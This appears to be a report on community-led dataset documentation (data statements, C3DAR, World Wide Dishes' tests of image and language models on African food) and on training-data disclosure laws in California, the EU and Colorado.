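McMillan-Major (2023), in *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, describes how she revised the data statement with Bender and Friedman. In May 2020, 38 people from 16 countries, nearly all of them language technology researchers, met online for three days. They drafted data statements for 29 of their own datasets, working in small groups where one person interviewed another about a dataset. An outsider's questions helped draw out useful detail from a dataset's developers.

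The organisers studied the drafts to find where the form had confused people. They also compared the form with the datasheet, which led to five smaller changes. The second version has 15 headings, up from nine, including new ones for limitations, ethical review and a glossary. The old recording quality heading was meant for audio and video equipment, but participants had also used it for problems such as errors in scanned text and broken links, so the organisers widened it.

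The second version comes with 63 pieces of advice, and the entries on speakers and labellers have the most. One recommendation is to decide at the start of a project which personal details to collect, because some need an ethics board's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) says that data statements written for old datasets are worth having but lack whatever details the datasets' makers have forgotten.

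The workshop improved the form for the people who fill it in. The organisers designed the workshop for practitioners, so it could not establish how speakers want to be described in a dataset.

### The rules communities write for researchers

McMillan-Major collected 35 existing ethical guidelines, licences and archive policies from six regions of the world and from signed-language organisations. Communities had written most of them. She then labelled each sentence with the principle it expressed, using a list adapted from the ethics code of the International Society of Ethnobiology.

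Reciprocity, meaning that both sides benefit and share fairly, was the most common principle in the documents that communities wrote, but it ranked tenth in those by research institutions and governments. The archives' policies covered ownership and permission at length, but no sentence in them was labelled as being about collaboration.

These rankings are fragile. Bender independently labelled four of the documents, and the two readers' agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Several principles overlap, so the readers often disagreed about which of two similar labels to use. The difference between first and tenth place is large enough to take seriously, but another reader could easily rank the top three differently.

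In a closer reading, McMillan-Major found support for self-determination in more than half of the documents. A protocol by the Khoikhoi of southern Africa, for example, treats consent as a process in which the community holds its own discussions and decides collectively. In a standard datasheet, creators report whether the individuals in the data consented, but no question covers a decision by the group.

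Communities also want recognition, but they don't agree on its form. In some communities, co-authorship can cause offence if one person stands out from the rest or speaks for them, though researchers tend to assume that offering it is generous. She also identified respect and honesty as values. The documents require researchers to disclose fully, while a community may keep sensitive knowledge to itself and is being honest if it simply says that it cannot share it.

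The signed-language documents had a more practical emphasis. They most often called for diligence, particularly for researchers to have some command of the sign language they study.

McMillan-Major left the word "stakeholder" out of her toolkit because many Indigenous communities in the Americas reject it. They hold rights to their land and languages, and are not just one interested party among others. In Canada, the word also recalls settlers who marked out land with wooden stakes before any treaty.

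### Questions to settle before recording anyone

The toolkit, C3DAR (Collaborative Discussions for the Documentation and Design of Linguistic Archival Resources), combines the second version of the data statement with parts of the datasheet and the lessons from the 35 documents. McMillan-Major intends for a community and its research partners to work through the 17 headings together before they collect any data, while they can still change the plan or drop it.

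| Subject | What creators report in a datasheet | What the partners discuss with C3DAR |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why they made the dataset | How it will support the community's goals |
| Groups | Which subpopulations it identifies | How the community itself defines the categories |
| Consent | Whether the people in the data agreed | Whether consent should be individual or collective |
| Access | How others can get the dataset, and under what licence | Which parts are for everyone, for certain groups, or for community members only |
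| Use | Tasks to avoid | Whether to allow research, use in court, technical development or commercial products |
| Removal | Whether people can withdraw consent | How to remove someone's data or material that is sensitive for the community |

Some of the advice would never appear in a finished document. For instance, the partners should decide early how to settle disputes, and should explain openly why they recruited particular community members, so that others don't become suspicious.

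Other advice corrects practices that suit spoken languages but not signed ones. For example, many researchers blur faces in video to protect people's privacy. In a signed language the face carries part of the meaning, so blurring can ruin the data. McMillan-Major suggests restricting access to the video instead.

Nobody used C3DAR to build a dataset during McMillan-Major's research. She illustrated it with invented cases and discussed it with five researchers who create language datasets, including specialists in Eastern Cherokee and American Sign Language. Their feedback was generally favourable, but one thought the toolkit could add to bureaucracy and become a checklist that people have to complete before they can start work. McMillan-Major admits the irony of having developed a toolkit for collaboration largely on her own, because she had no time to set up a partnership. She also read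 only documents in English, so communities that publish in other languages, or not at all, had no influence on the toolkit.

C3DAR is a well-researched proposal, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a dataset less biased. Its most promising feature is that communities can object to a category before recording starts, when it can still be changed. If they object after 10,000 recordings, they can only hope for a caveat in the documentation.

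### Principles, labels and a licence

C3DAR still depends on researchers being willing to use it. Indigenous organisations have also created their own instruments, which let a community state its terms even if no researcher invites it to.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They respond to the earlier FAIR principles, which call on scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. McMillan-Major argues against supporters of open data that people need computers and technical knowledge to benefit from an open dataset, and that some data should never be reused because researchers took it without consent. Under CARE, a community can assert authority over data about its people even if a university legally owns the recordings. A datasheet's creator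 could describe the university's licence accurately but omit the community's claim.

Local Contexts, founded in 2010 by Jane Anderson and Kim Christen, supplies labels that a community can adapt in its own words and attach to individual recordings, photographs or biological data. A label can state that a song belongs to a certain season, that only women should see a photograph, or that the material is not for commercial use. A datasheet's general section on uses has no obvious place for a rule about how people should treat one song in a particular season. The labels have little legal force, so they only affect people who are willing to respect them.

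Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, uses its recordings of the Māori language to build speech recognition. Under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, it holds the recordings on behalf of the people who made them and does not claim to own them. Outsiders must ask for permission, which depends on respecting Māori values and passing benefits back to Māori. The broadcaster can therefore refuse a particular company before it uses the recordings.

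A creator could usefully copy any of these terms into the distribution section of a datasheet, but whether to include them would be the creator's choice. Here the community makes that choice, and if it also controls access to the data, it can enforce a refusal without the creator's cooperation.

None of these instruments was designed to reveal bias in a model. A recording with a label may still be a poor sample of the language. A community that refuses access may leave its language out of commercial products. Te Hiku Media avoids this by building its own tools, but few communities have the money or engineers to do the same.

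### World Wide Dishes

The second project did test models. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small team of volunteers, most of them African machine learning researchers, built a dataset called World Wide Dishes. They chose food because everybody eats and because dishes carry a good deal of history and religion. Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, a South African at the University of Oxford, started the project in October 2023.

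Contributors filled in an online form about a dish from their own lives. They gave its name in a local language, its region, its ingredients and, if they could, a photograph. Several of the other questions came from contributors. After focus groups, the organisers added fields such as the time of day people eat the dish and the utensils they use, which they say they would not have known to ask about.

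By the end of the main campaign in April 2024, more than 170 people had taken part, and the dataset held 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. The distribution is uneven because the team deliberately sought dishes from places that the web covers badly. Africa accounts for 512 dishes, Europe for 58 and South America for 11.

### What the community ambassadors did

The team recruited contributors through people it called community ambassadors, who came from the regions they covered. General appeals on social media, even from ambassadors, brought in few dishes, and personal messages worked much better. One ambassador had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years, and thought this was why people there trusted the project not to take advantage of them.

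Ambassadors also removed obstacles that the organisers had not noticed. They asked for a website that would work on slow mobile connections, and 62% of contributors used a phone. They pointed out that people could translate and read the university's consent form without understanding it, so the team put a short version before it and explained terms such as "cookies". An ambassador filled in the form for contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who could not reach the site.

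Much of the knowledge was not online. A contributor from Cameroon had to ask their mother and grandmother how to make dishes they had grown up eating. A dataset assembled from websites would have missed those dishes, and its makers could have written a complete and honest datasheet without learning that the dishes existed.

### Dishes that the web leaves out

*The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) compares its 765 community dishes with WorldCuisines, a set of 2,414 dishes taken from Wikipedia and its sister sites. WorldCuisines lacked 462 of the community dishes. This figure is probably a little high, because software matched the names and could treat two spellings of one dish as different dishes. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as "at least 415", which is still more than half.

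Even when a dataset includes a food, its entry can be misleading. WorldCuisines has one entry for "pottage", which it links to many countries and illustrates with a potato and truffle dish. In Nigeria, pottage is a category, like soup, and an ambassador confirmed that adalu, úkwà and akìdì are three distinct dishes within it. By contrast, the dataset has ten separate entries for Italian stuffed pasta.

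A standard count by country could not show this problem. It would record that Nigeria has a pottage, so a developer would have no reason to think anything was missing, but a Nigerian cook could see the mistake immediately.

### Judging pictures of familiar food

In the main test, the researchers used three image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, to make pictures of 30 dishes from each of five African countries and the United States. They used a plain request that named the dish and its country, as an ordinary user might. Volunteers from each country then filled in a questionnaire about the pictures of their own country's food.

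| Country | Correct food, DALL-E 2 | Correct food, DALL-E 3 | Correct food, Stable Diffusion | "Disturbing" pictures, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Cameroon | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| Kenya | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| Nigeria | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 31.5% |
| South Africa | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| United States | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% | 3.1% |

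The results for Cameroon show most clearly why the reviewers had to know the food. They rated at least 97% of each program's pictures as clear and recognisable, and nearly 100% for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, but at most 19% showed the right dish. A reviewer who didn't know Cameroonian food might well have accepted a clear picture of the wrong dish.

Reviewers also noted that when a program could not reproduce an African dish, it tended to draw a generic soup or stew with unrelated vegetables. Pictures of Algerian food often left out the meat. Food from Cameroon and Nigeria repeatedly appeared in rough clay bowls, regardless of how people serve it, and crockery had vaguely "African" patterns that meant nothing to the reviewers. They did say that some designs in the Algerian pictures were at least typical of North Africa.

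The gap between the United States and the African countries is too large to dismiss, but the comparison has flaws. Different people judged each country's pictures, and Nigerians may have been stricter or quicker to call a picture disturbing. Some dishes had only one reviewer. The team had to add American dishes to its own collection to make up the US set, and could have unintentionally chosen well-known ones. Language probably matters too, because an English name that lists the ingredients can help a program a great deal, while a name in a Cameroonian language gives it no such help. That still puts Cameroonian users at a disadvantage, but a developer would fix it differently from a program lacking information about what the food looks like.

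OpenAI's programs did not produce images of *maharagwe ya nazi*, a common dish of beans in coconut milk, apparently because a safety filter reacted to *nazi*, the Swahili word for "coconut". It took a Swahili speaker to explain this failure. The programs also produced no images of dishes from Sudan or Eritrea.

### Automatic scores and the language models

Volunteers can't check millions of pictures, so Magomere and colleagues tried to automate part of the review. They used CLIP, a program that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, to compare each picture with flattering phrases such as "fine dining" and unflattering ones such as "greasy". A picture's score was supposed to be its average match with the flattering phrases minus its average match with the unflattering ones.

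The formula in the paper doesn't calculate that, because it multiplies the unflattering matches by −1 and then subtracts them, which adds them to the score. If a picture matches the flattering phrases at 0.30 and the unflattering ones at 0.20, the score should be 0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. A greasier-looking picture would score higher. The researchers say that the ten best and ten worst pictures agreed with the reviewers' opinions, so their software may well use the right formula, and the mistake may be only in the paper.

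A second reason for caution is that the automatic score was low for both Africa and North America, although reviewers from the United States had found their pictures mostly accurate. "Cheap" and "greasy" are insults when a program applies them to a festive Nigerian dish, but they may be fair descriptions of a hamburger. Unlike a reviewer, CLIP can't tell these cases apart.

The team also tested language models on the dishes. Given only a dish's name, GPT-3.5 identified a correct country for 61% of African dishes, compared with at least 90% for every other continent. Two versions of Llama 3 scored 45% and 50% for Africa and at least 79% elsewhere. The make-up of the collection may explain part of this gap. Africa has more than 50 countries to choose from, and many of its entries were local dishes that the team had sought out because the web lacks them.

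The models sometimes labelled real dishes as fictional. One version of Llama 3 did this with an Algerian dish, *aliwa tizalfawen*, and then generated a made-up recipe for it. The researchers call such answers shockingly common, but they found them for about 1% or less of the African dishes with each model. The largest model had a higher rate for European dishes, though that was only two dishes out of 58.

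These models are now out of date and newer ones may do much better, so the scores are mainly useful as evidence about the method.

### What the comparison leaves open

The study by Magomere and colleagues is the best evidence so far that community knowledge exposes bias, because the reviewers found specific errors and the researchers counted them. The researchers made comparisons with American food, other continents and a dataset from Wikipedia. They did not compare their findings with the model cards or datasheets for the systems they tested, so it is unclear from the study how many of these errors the developers had already recorded.

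A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask a developer to write a model card for an image generator in the usual way, ask reviewers from several countries to examine the same generator, and count the problems that only one side found. The developer would presumably find some that the reviewers missed, such as failures that show up only across thousands of pictures.

World Wide Dishes has a datasheet that follows Gebru and colleagues' standard questions. Under the question about errors, the team writes that it treats the ambassadors as the experts and will correct mistakes in consultation with the communities concerned. Under the question about upsetting content, the team warns that some foods may disturb people who are not used to them and says it will not remove pictures of those foods. A standard form can evidently record a community's point of view when people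 from that community fill it in.

### Unpaid work and few voices

The contributors were unpaid. Hall and colleagues would have preferred to pay them but had no funding for it, and paying people in so many countries would have been hard to organise. Some ambassadors felt uneasy about requesting free labour, so they asked fewer friends and relatives than they could have. The project did have computing support from Google and OpenAI, a kind of grant that makes it easier to test a model than to pay the people who know whether its answers are right. The team spent about $700 on OpenAI's image generators.

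The researchers also worried about what they were promising contributors. Ambassadors recruited people partly by showing them how badly existing systems represented their food. The examples were accurate and the approach worked, but it could sound like a warning that people who didn't take part would be left out. Hall and colleagues doubt that better data alone can undo centuries of discrimination, and they think contributors should hear that before they agree to help.

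The dataset doesn't represent whole countries either. On the project's public leaderboard, 22 people had supplied Nigeria's 103 dishes, but only four had supplied Algeria's 85, and one person had supplied all 33 from the Philippines. Contributors needed to know some English or French, or have someone to help them. An ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of the three largest ethnic groups in Nigeria, were under-represented, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to tell others about the project. A count of dishes by country would not have revealed this gap, because Nigeria ranked first.

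The team sensibly declined to settle disagreements about which country a dish belongs to. Borders have moved, people have migrated, and neighbours cook the same dishes with different ingredients. An ambassador for Egypt ended up less sure what Egyptian food is. If the form had only a single box for "country of origin", contributors would have had to settle a question that they had good reasons to leave open.

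### Recording something also exposes it

Once a community has written its knowledge down, other people can use it. The World Wide Dishes team published its data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. The team also bans using the data to write prompts for generating training data. The licence doesn't include this ban, so a company that read only the licence could easily miss the ban.

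The collection's openness also caused it to lose entries. Contributors often uploaded pictures from the internet, and the team had to delete submissions when it could not establish who owned the image. Hall and colleagues regret that this erased some valuable cultural knowledge. Ambassadors held regular online sessions to explain the rules, which saved some entries but took up a lot of volunteers' time.

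Most people would probably accept the risk of an open licence for recipes, but the possible harm is greater with a sacred story, or with recordings that a company could use to imitate someone's voice. Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that discussing a dataset's purpose with contributors does not give those contributors control over its later use. C3DAR advises setting up a removal process, but this would help only partly because, as McMillan-Major recognises, nobody can easily recall copies that others have downloaded.

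In one of her invented cases, a deaf developer and a linguist deal with this before any harm occurs. They plan to film people using American Sign Language to train a kitchen assistant. As they work through C3DAR, they realise that they can't protect the signers' privacy without blurring their faces, which must be visible for the program to work. They give up the dataset and instead design a program that each user trains at home, on a device that keeps the recordings private.

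## Training data disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Datasheets and model cards began as voluntary documents, so companies could leave out any question they disliked. Two laws now require companies to publish some information about their training data, and a large chatbot usually falls under both. California's law covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and the European Union's covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

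### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 3111 of the Civil Code. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of a generative AI system's training datasets on their websites before they offer the system to Californians, whether free or paid. They must do the same for each substantial modification. The requirement covers systems released since 1 January 2022.

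A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a system for the public, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Another firm, Goodwin (2026), concludes that the law seems to cover companies that materially modify someone else's model, as well as the large laboratories. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

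The table lists the twelve items, with the answers from OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The statement is under 300 words.

| Item required by the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
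| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens (words or fragments of data) |
| 4. Types of data points, or of labels | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Some comes through partnerships |
| 7. Personal information | Possibly some |
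| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Possibly some |
| 9. Cleaning and processing, and the purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. Date of first use | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data (made by AI) | Yes |

None of the twelve items is about bias or affected groups. The fourth could still expose a bias, because it requires developers of labelled datasets to describe the types of labels. If Action Data's client had published its list of seven ethnicities, a reader could have seen that it had no category for people from the Middle East. OpenAI's answer to this item lists only four broad kinds of content.

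Speakers of a minority language can't learn from this statement whether OpenAI trained its models on their language, and disabled people can't learn how the models might describe disability or respond to unusual speech. The statement covers all of the company's generative systems at once, so readers can't use it to compare one OpenAI model with another. For more information, OpenAI directs readers to its system cards, which mostly cover other dangers.

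PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's early filing as about as broad as OpenAI's. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists the sources as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, and gives their purpose as furthering the company's mission to unite emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence". Such general answers give consumers almost nothing to compare, although Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that Jacqui Irwin, the California legislator behind the bill, had expected them to use the summaries to compare competing systems.

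### The European template

The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. All providers, including those that give their models away, must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

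The form has three parts. Providers identify the model and give the size and general character of its training data. They list the sources, including public datasets, licensed material, websites, user data and synthetic data. Finally, they explain how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

In the notice, the Commission puts copyright first among its reasons for the summary and data protection second. It also hopes the summary will let companies that build products on a model judge how diverse the training data is, so that they can protect people from discrimination and respect linguistic and cultural diversity. It hopes researchers will be able to assess possible harms as well.

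Only a few fields serve those last two aims. Providers describe the languages in the data, focusing on the EU's official ones, and the web pages they collected, including the pages' geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics. They also describe "national/regional or demographic specificities", but only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report. No field requires providers to check for bias, list missing groups or report test results by group.

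The EU's size threshold makes small groups harder to see, because providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that they used. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, far more than any collection of text in Breton, the Celtic language of Brittany, contains.

The list of websites is more promising. Large providers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they took content from, ranked by the amount taken. A Breton speaker could search that list for Breton-language newspapers and cultural sites. If none were there, that would be a good reason to test the model in Breton, though it would not prove that the model can't use the language.

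### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers the form's question about languages in one sentence, which describes "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages" and mentions other languages from around the world. Breton, Basque and Catalan aren't official EU languages, so they can only fall under those other languages. Even a speaker of Maltese, which is official, can't tell how much text "substantial" means.

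OpenAI gives kinds of website, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", where the template calls for domain names. The notice describes the list as a summary in narrative form, which may be OpenAI's justification. But the template's instructions are to list names, and the AI Office can request corrections. Common Crawl, a huge public copy of web pages, is the only dataset OpenAI names.

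OpenAI reveals more in its answer about synthetic data, where it says it used AI models to produce extra examples for areas where training data is scarce, including languages. A speaker of a small language can infer that GPT-6 Astra may have learned the language partly from text that no native speaker wrote. OpenAI doesn't say which languages it did this for, or whether any speakers checked the examples.

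The summary does not mention disability, although OpenAI lists alt text, the image descriptions that blind people's software reads aloud, among its web data. A blind reader can therefore learn that OpenAI used this text, but not how well the model describes images to blind people. The company trained the model on more than a million hours each of audio and video, and describes much of it as spoken or narrated. A person who stutters can't tell whether any of the speakers stutter, and a deaf person can't tell whether the videos include sign language.

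These gaps result partly from the form. Even an exact list of training data would not show people how a model treats them, since developers can filter the data and change the model's behaviour later. Readers need test results to learn that. The form has a place for a link to a model card, which could include results by group, but OpenAI enters only the model's name there.

### Bias checks in confidential files

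The AI Act does require some developers to look for bias, under separate rules for high-risk systems. Such systems include programs that employers use to choose staff and that banks use to assess borrowers. Under Article 10, providers must examine their data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify relevant gaps in the data.

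Annex IV of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out the technical file that providers must keep. The file must include "datasheets" that describe the training data, including where it came from and how the provider selected and labelled it. Providers must also record how accurate the system is for specific groups of people it will be used on. The file is much closer to what Gebru and Mitchell proposed than either public summary is.

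The public can't read these files. Providers keep them for regulators and for the organisations that certify some high-risk systems, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain them. A company that uses the system receives instructions, which should describe how well the system performs for particular groups where appropriate. A rejected job applicant can request an explanation of the system's role in the decision but has no right to see the file.

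Providers of general-purpose models also keep a confidential file describing any methods they used to detect bias, which the AI Office can request. Under European law, information about bias therefore goes mostly to regulators rather than into the public summary, which mostly concerns copyright.

Secrecy has some advantages. A provider may tell a regulator about a failure that it would never publish, and an equality body can have expertise that the developer lacks. But a regulator who reads that a system has similar error rates for men and women may not think to ask about a dialect, and the speakers of that dialect, who might think to ask, can't see the file.

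The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

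The same law widened access to data for bias tests. European privacy law strictly protects information on race, health and sexual orientation, which developers may need for such tests. Under the new Article 4a of the EU AI Act, providers and users of AI systems and models may process this information to find and correct serious biases, if no other data will do, they meet strict safeguards and they delete the data afterwards. Privacy law is therefore a weaker excuse for not testing. For systems outside the high-risk category, however, the article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

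### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have given developers of high-risk systems a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and its documentation rules were part of that duty. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues note that the act mentioned data cards by name. The act's definition of discrimination included disability and limited proficiency in English, as shown in a copy marked up by the software trade association BSA (2024).

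The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, but existing discrimination law still applies.

The new act requires developers to describe a system's intended uses, its categories of training data and its known limitations and risks to the companies that use it for decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers need not publish this information. Because they must disclose only the limitations and risks they know of, a developer who never tested a hiring program on applicants with a speech impairment has nothing to report about how it treats them. The act therefore gives cautious companies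 a reason not to run such tests.

Under the new act, the company must tell people who receive an unfavourable decision what part the system played, in plain language and within 30 days. They can have incorrect personal data corrected, but they can't demand a correction to a score or prediction. They can also request a human review, although only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act mentions disability and limited English in a rule about making notices accessible. It excludes content moderation, so it would not cover a newspaper's use of a tool like Perspective.

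| Document | What it must contain about bias or groups | Who can read it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California summary | Nothing specific | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| EU training content summary | Languages, and demographic details where practicable | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| EU file on a high-risk system | Data selection and labelling, and accuracy for specific groups | Regulators, certifiers and rights authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
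| Colorado documentation | Known limitations and risks | Companies using the system | 1 January 2027 |

Enforcement in Colorado may be lenient at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw considered this promise too vague for businesses to rely on and requested a delay of at least 12 months. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date in *A view from DC*.

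### What went into the data, and why

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that more detailed public summaries would not be enough. Knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why a company chose that data, and Orr thinks those reasons determine whose data is included, whose interests the company protects and who bears the harm.

People build datasets through a long series of improvised decisions, but afterwards describe each step as if it had followed neatly from the last. Readers then can't see that the decisions could have been different, so they have nothing to contest. Orr adds that the summaries published so far don't show whether a dataset might affect some populations worse than others, and mentions a Stanford index that ranked training data among the most opaque aspects of AI.

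Orr's best example is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Companies don't disclose how their crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, English-language pages from institutions that many other sites link to. If a crawler ranks pages by their number of incoming links, it may never reach a Breton village newspaper, because few sites link to it. A Breton speaker could reasonably object to this rule, but only if they knew about it.

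OpenAI's European summary supports Orr on this point. The company names its crawler, GPTBot, and explains that it follows websites' instructions not to collect their pages, but does not explain how GPTBot chooses among the pages it is allowed to collect.

The California law does, however, require developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or modified them. OpenAI's and Inflection AI's answers about purpose were close to advertising. A new question about why a company chose its data could easily produce similar answers, unless it concerned a specific decision, such as how a crawler ranks pages.

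Orr may also underrate plain facts about content. The demographic table for Labeled Faces in the Wild showed readers a skew without explaining anyone's reasons. A complete list of domain names would similarly show any skew in languages. Reasons matter most when people want to change how a company builds its next dataset, while facts about content may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust the current model.

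### Copyright, trade secrets and the xAI case

Lawmakers designed these summaries largely for purposes other than reporting bias, so it is somewhat unfair to judge them as bias reports. Four of California's twelve items are about intellectual property, licences or personal information, and the AI Act's explanation of the European summary specifically mentions copyright holders. A summary could help a photographer who wants to know whether a company might have used her pictures, but still not help a speaker whose dialect a model misunderstands.

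Companies also have a plausible argument for withholding details, because the choice and proportions of training data affect a model's quality and a competitor could copy them. The European Commission accepted this in part. It doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of their sources, and they report the amount of text, images, audio and video only in three very broad ranges.

A similar compromise might work for languages. The Commission could require developers to report the amount of text in each language as a broad range, such as under a million tokens, a million to a billion, or more than a billion. Breton speakers could then see roughly how much Breton a model was trained on, while developers would reveal very little to competitors.

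Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company argued that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets without compensation, and that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. The company hadn't shown that the law would expose any trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026). The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. The requirement's vagueness probably helped California, since it is hard to argue that a summary like OpenAI's would reveal trade secrets to a competitor.

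The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and in its brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In July, Bonta replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, by making companies give consumers facts that help them choose a product (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The appeal was still pending when Orr wrote at the end of October.

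The outcome could also affect documentation of bias. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undermine other current and future transparency laws. If California's defence succeeds, a later law could more easily require counts and test results than opinions. A company could object more strongly to stating whether its dataset is unfair to anyone than to reporting the number of hours of speech in each language, which is a fact about its product.

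Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups that filed briefs against xAI, called transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". The European law partly supports this view. Before it, a company could decline to describe the languages in its training data. Now the company must give some description, and the AI Office can challenge a poor one. The Commission can also revise the template as it gains experience, but neither law guarantees a stricter template, and companies that oppose the present duties would surely oppose one.

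### Who wrote the questions, and who can correct the answers

The European Commission consulted widely on its template. Its first consultation, in 2024, covered general-purpose AI as a whole and drew more than 430 responses. A later round on the template drew comments from 111 participants, including AI providers, business associations, copyright holders' organisations, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. Organisations for minority languages or disabled people could have taken part as civil society groups, but the notice does not show whether any did or what their comments changed. Affected communities had no vote or reserved role, and they had much less influence than the patients in STANDING Together.

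California's legislators wrote the twelve items into the statute itself rather than a separate template. Section 3111 gives affected communities no part in interpreting or revising the items, and it has no procedure for correcting a summary. A reader who thinks a summary is false can complain to the company or the attorney general, but the section doesn't require the company to reply or publish the objection.

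In Europe, the AI Office can demand corrections, but the people described in the data can't add their own. In its notice, the Commission encourages anyone with a legitimate interest to settle disputes through mediation or existing legal remedies. It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell people on request whether they used copyright-protected material from a particular website. A Breton newspaper could ask OpenAI whether GPTBot had collected its articles, but its readers have no comparable way to find out how much Breton the model learned from or who checked it.
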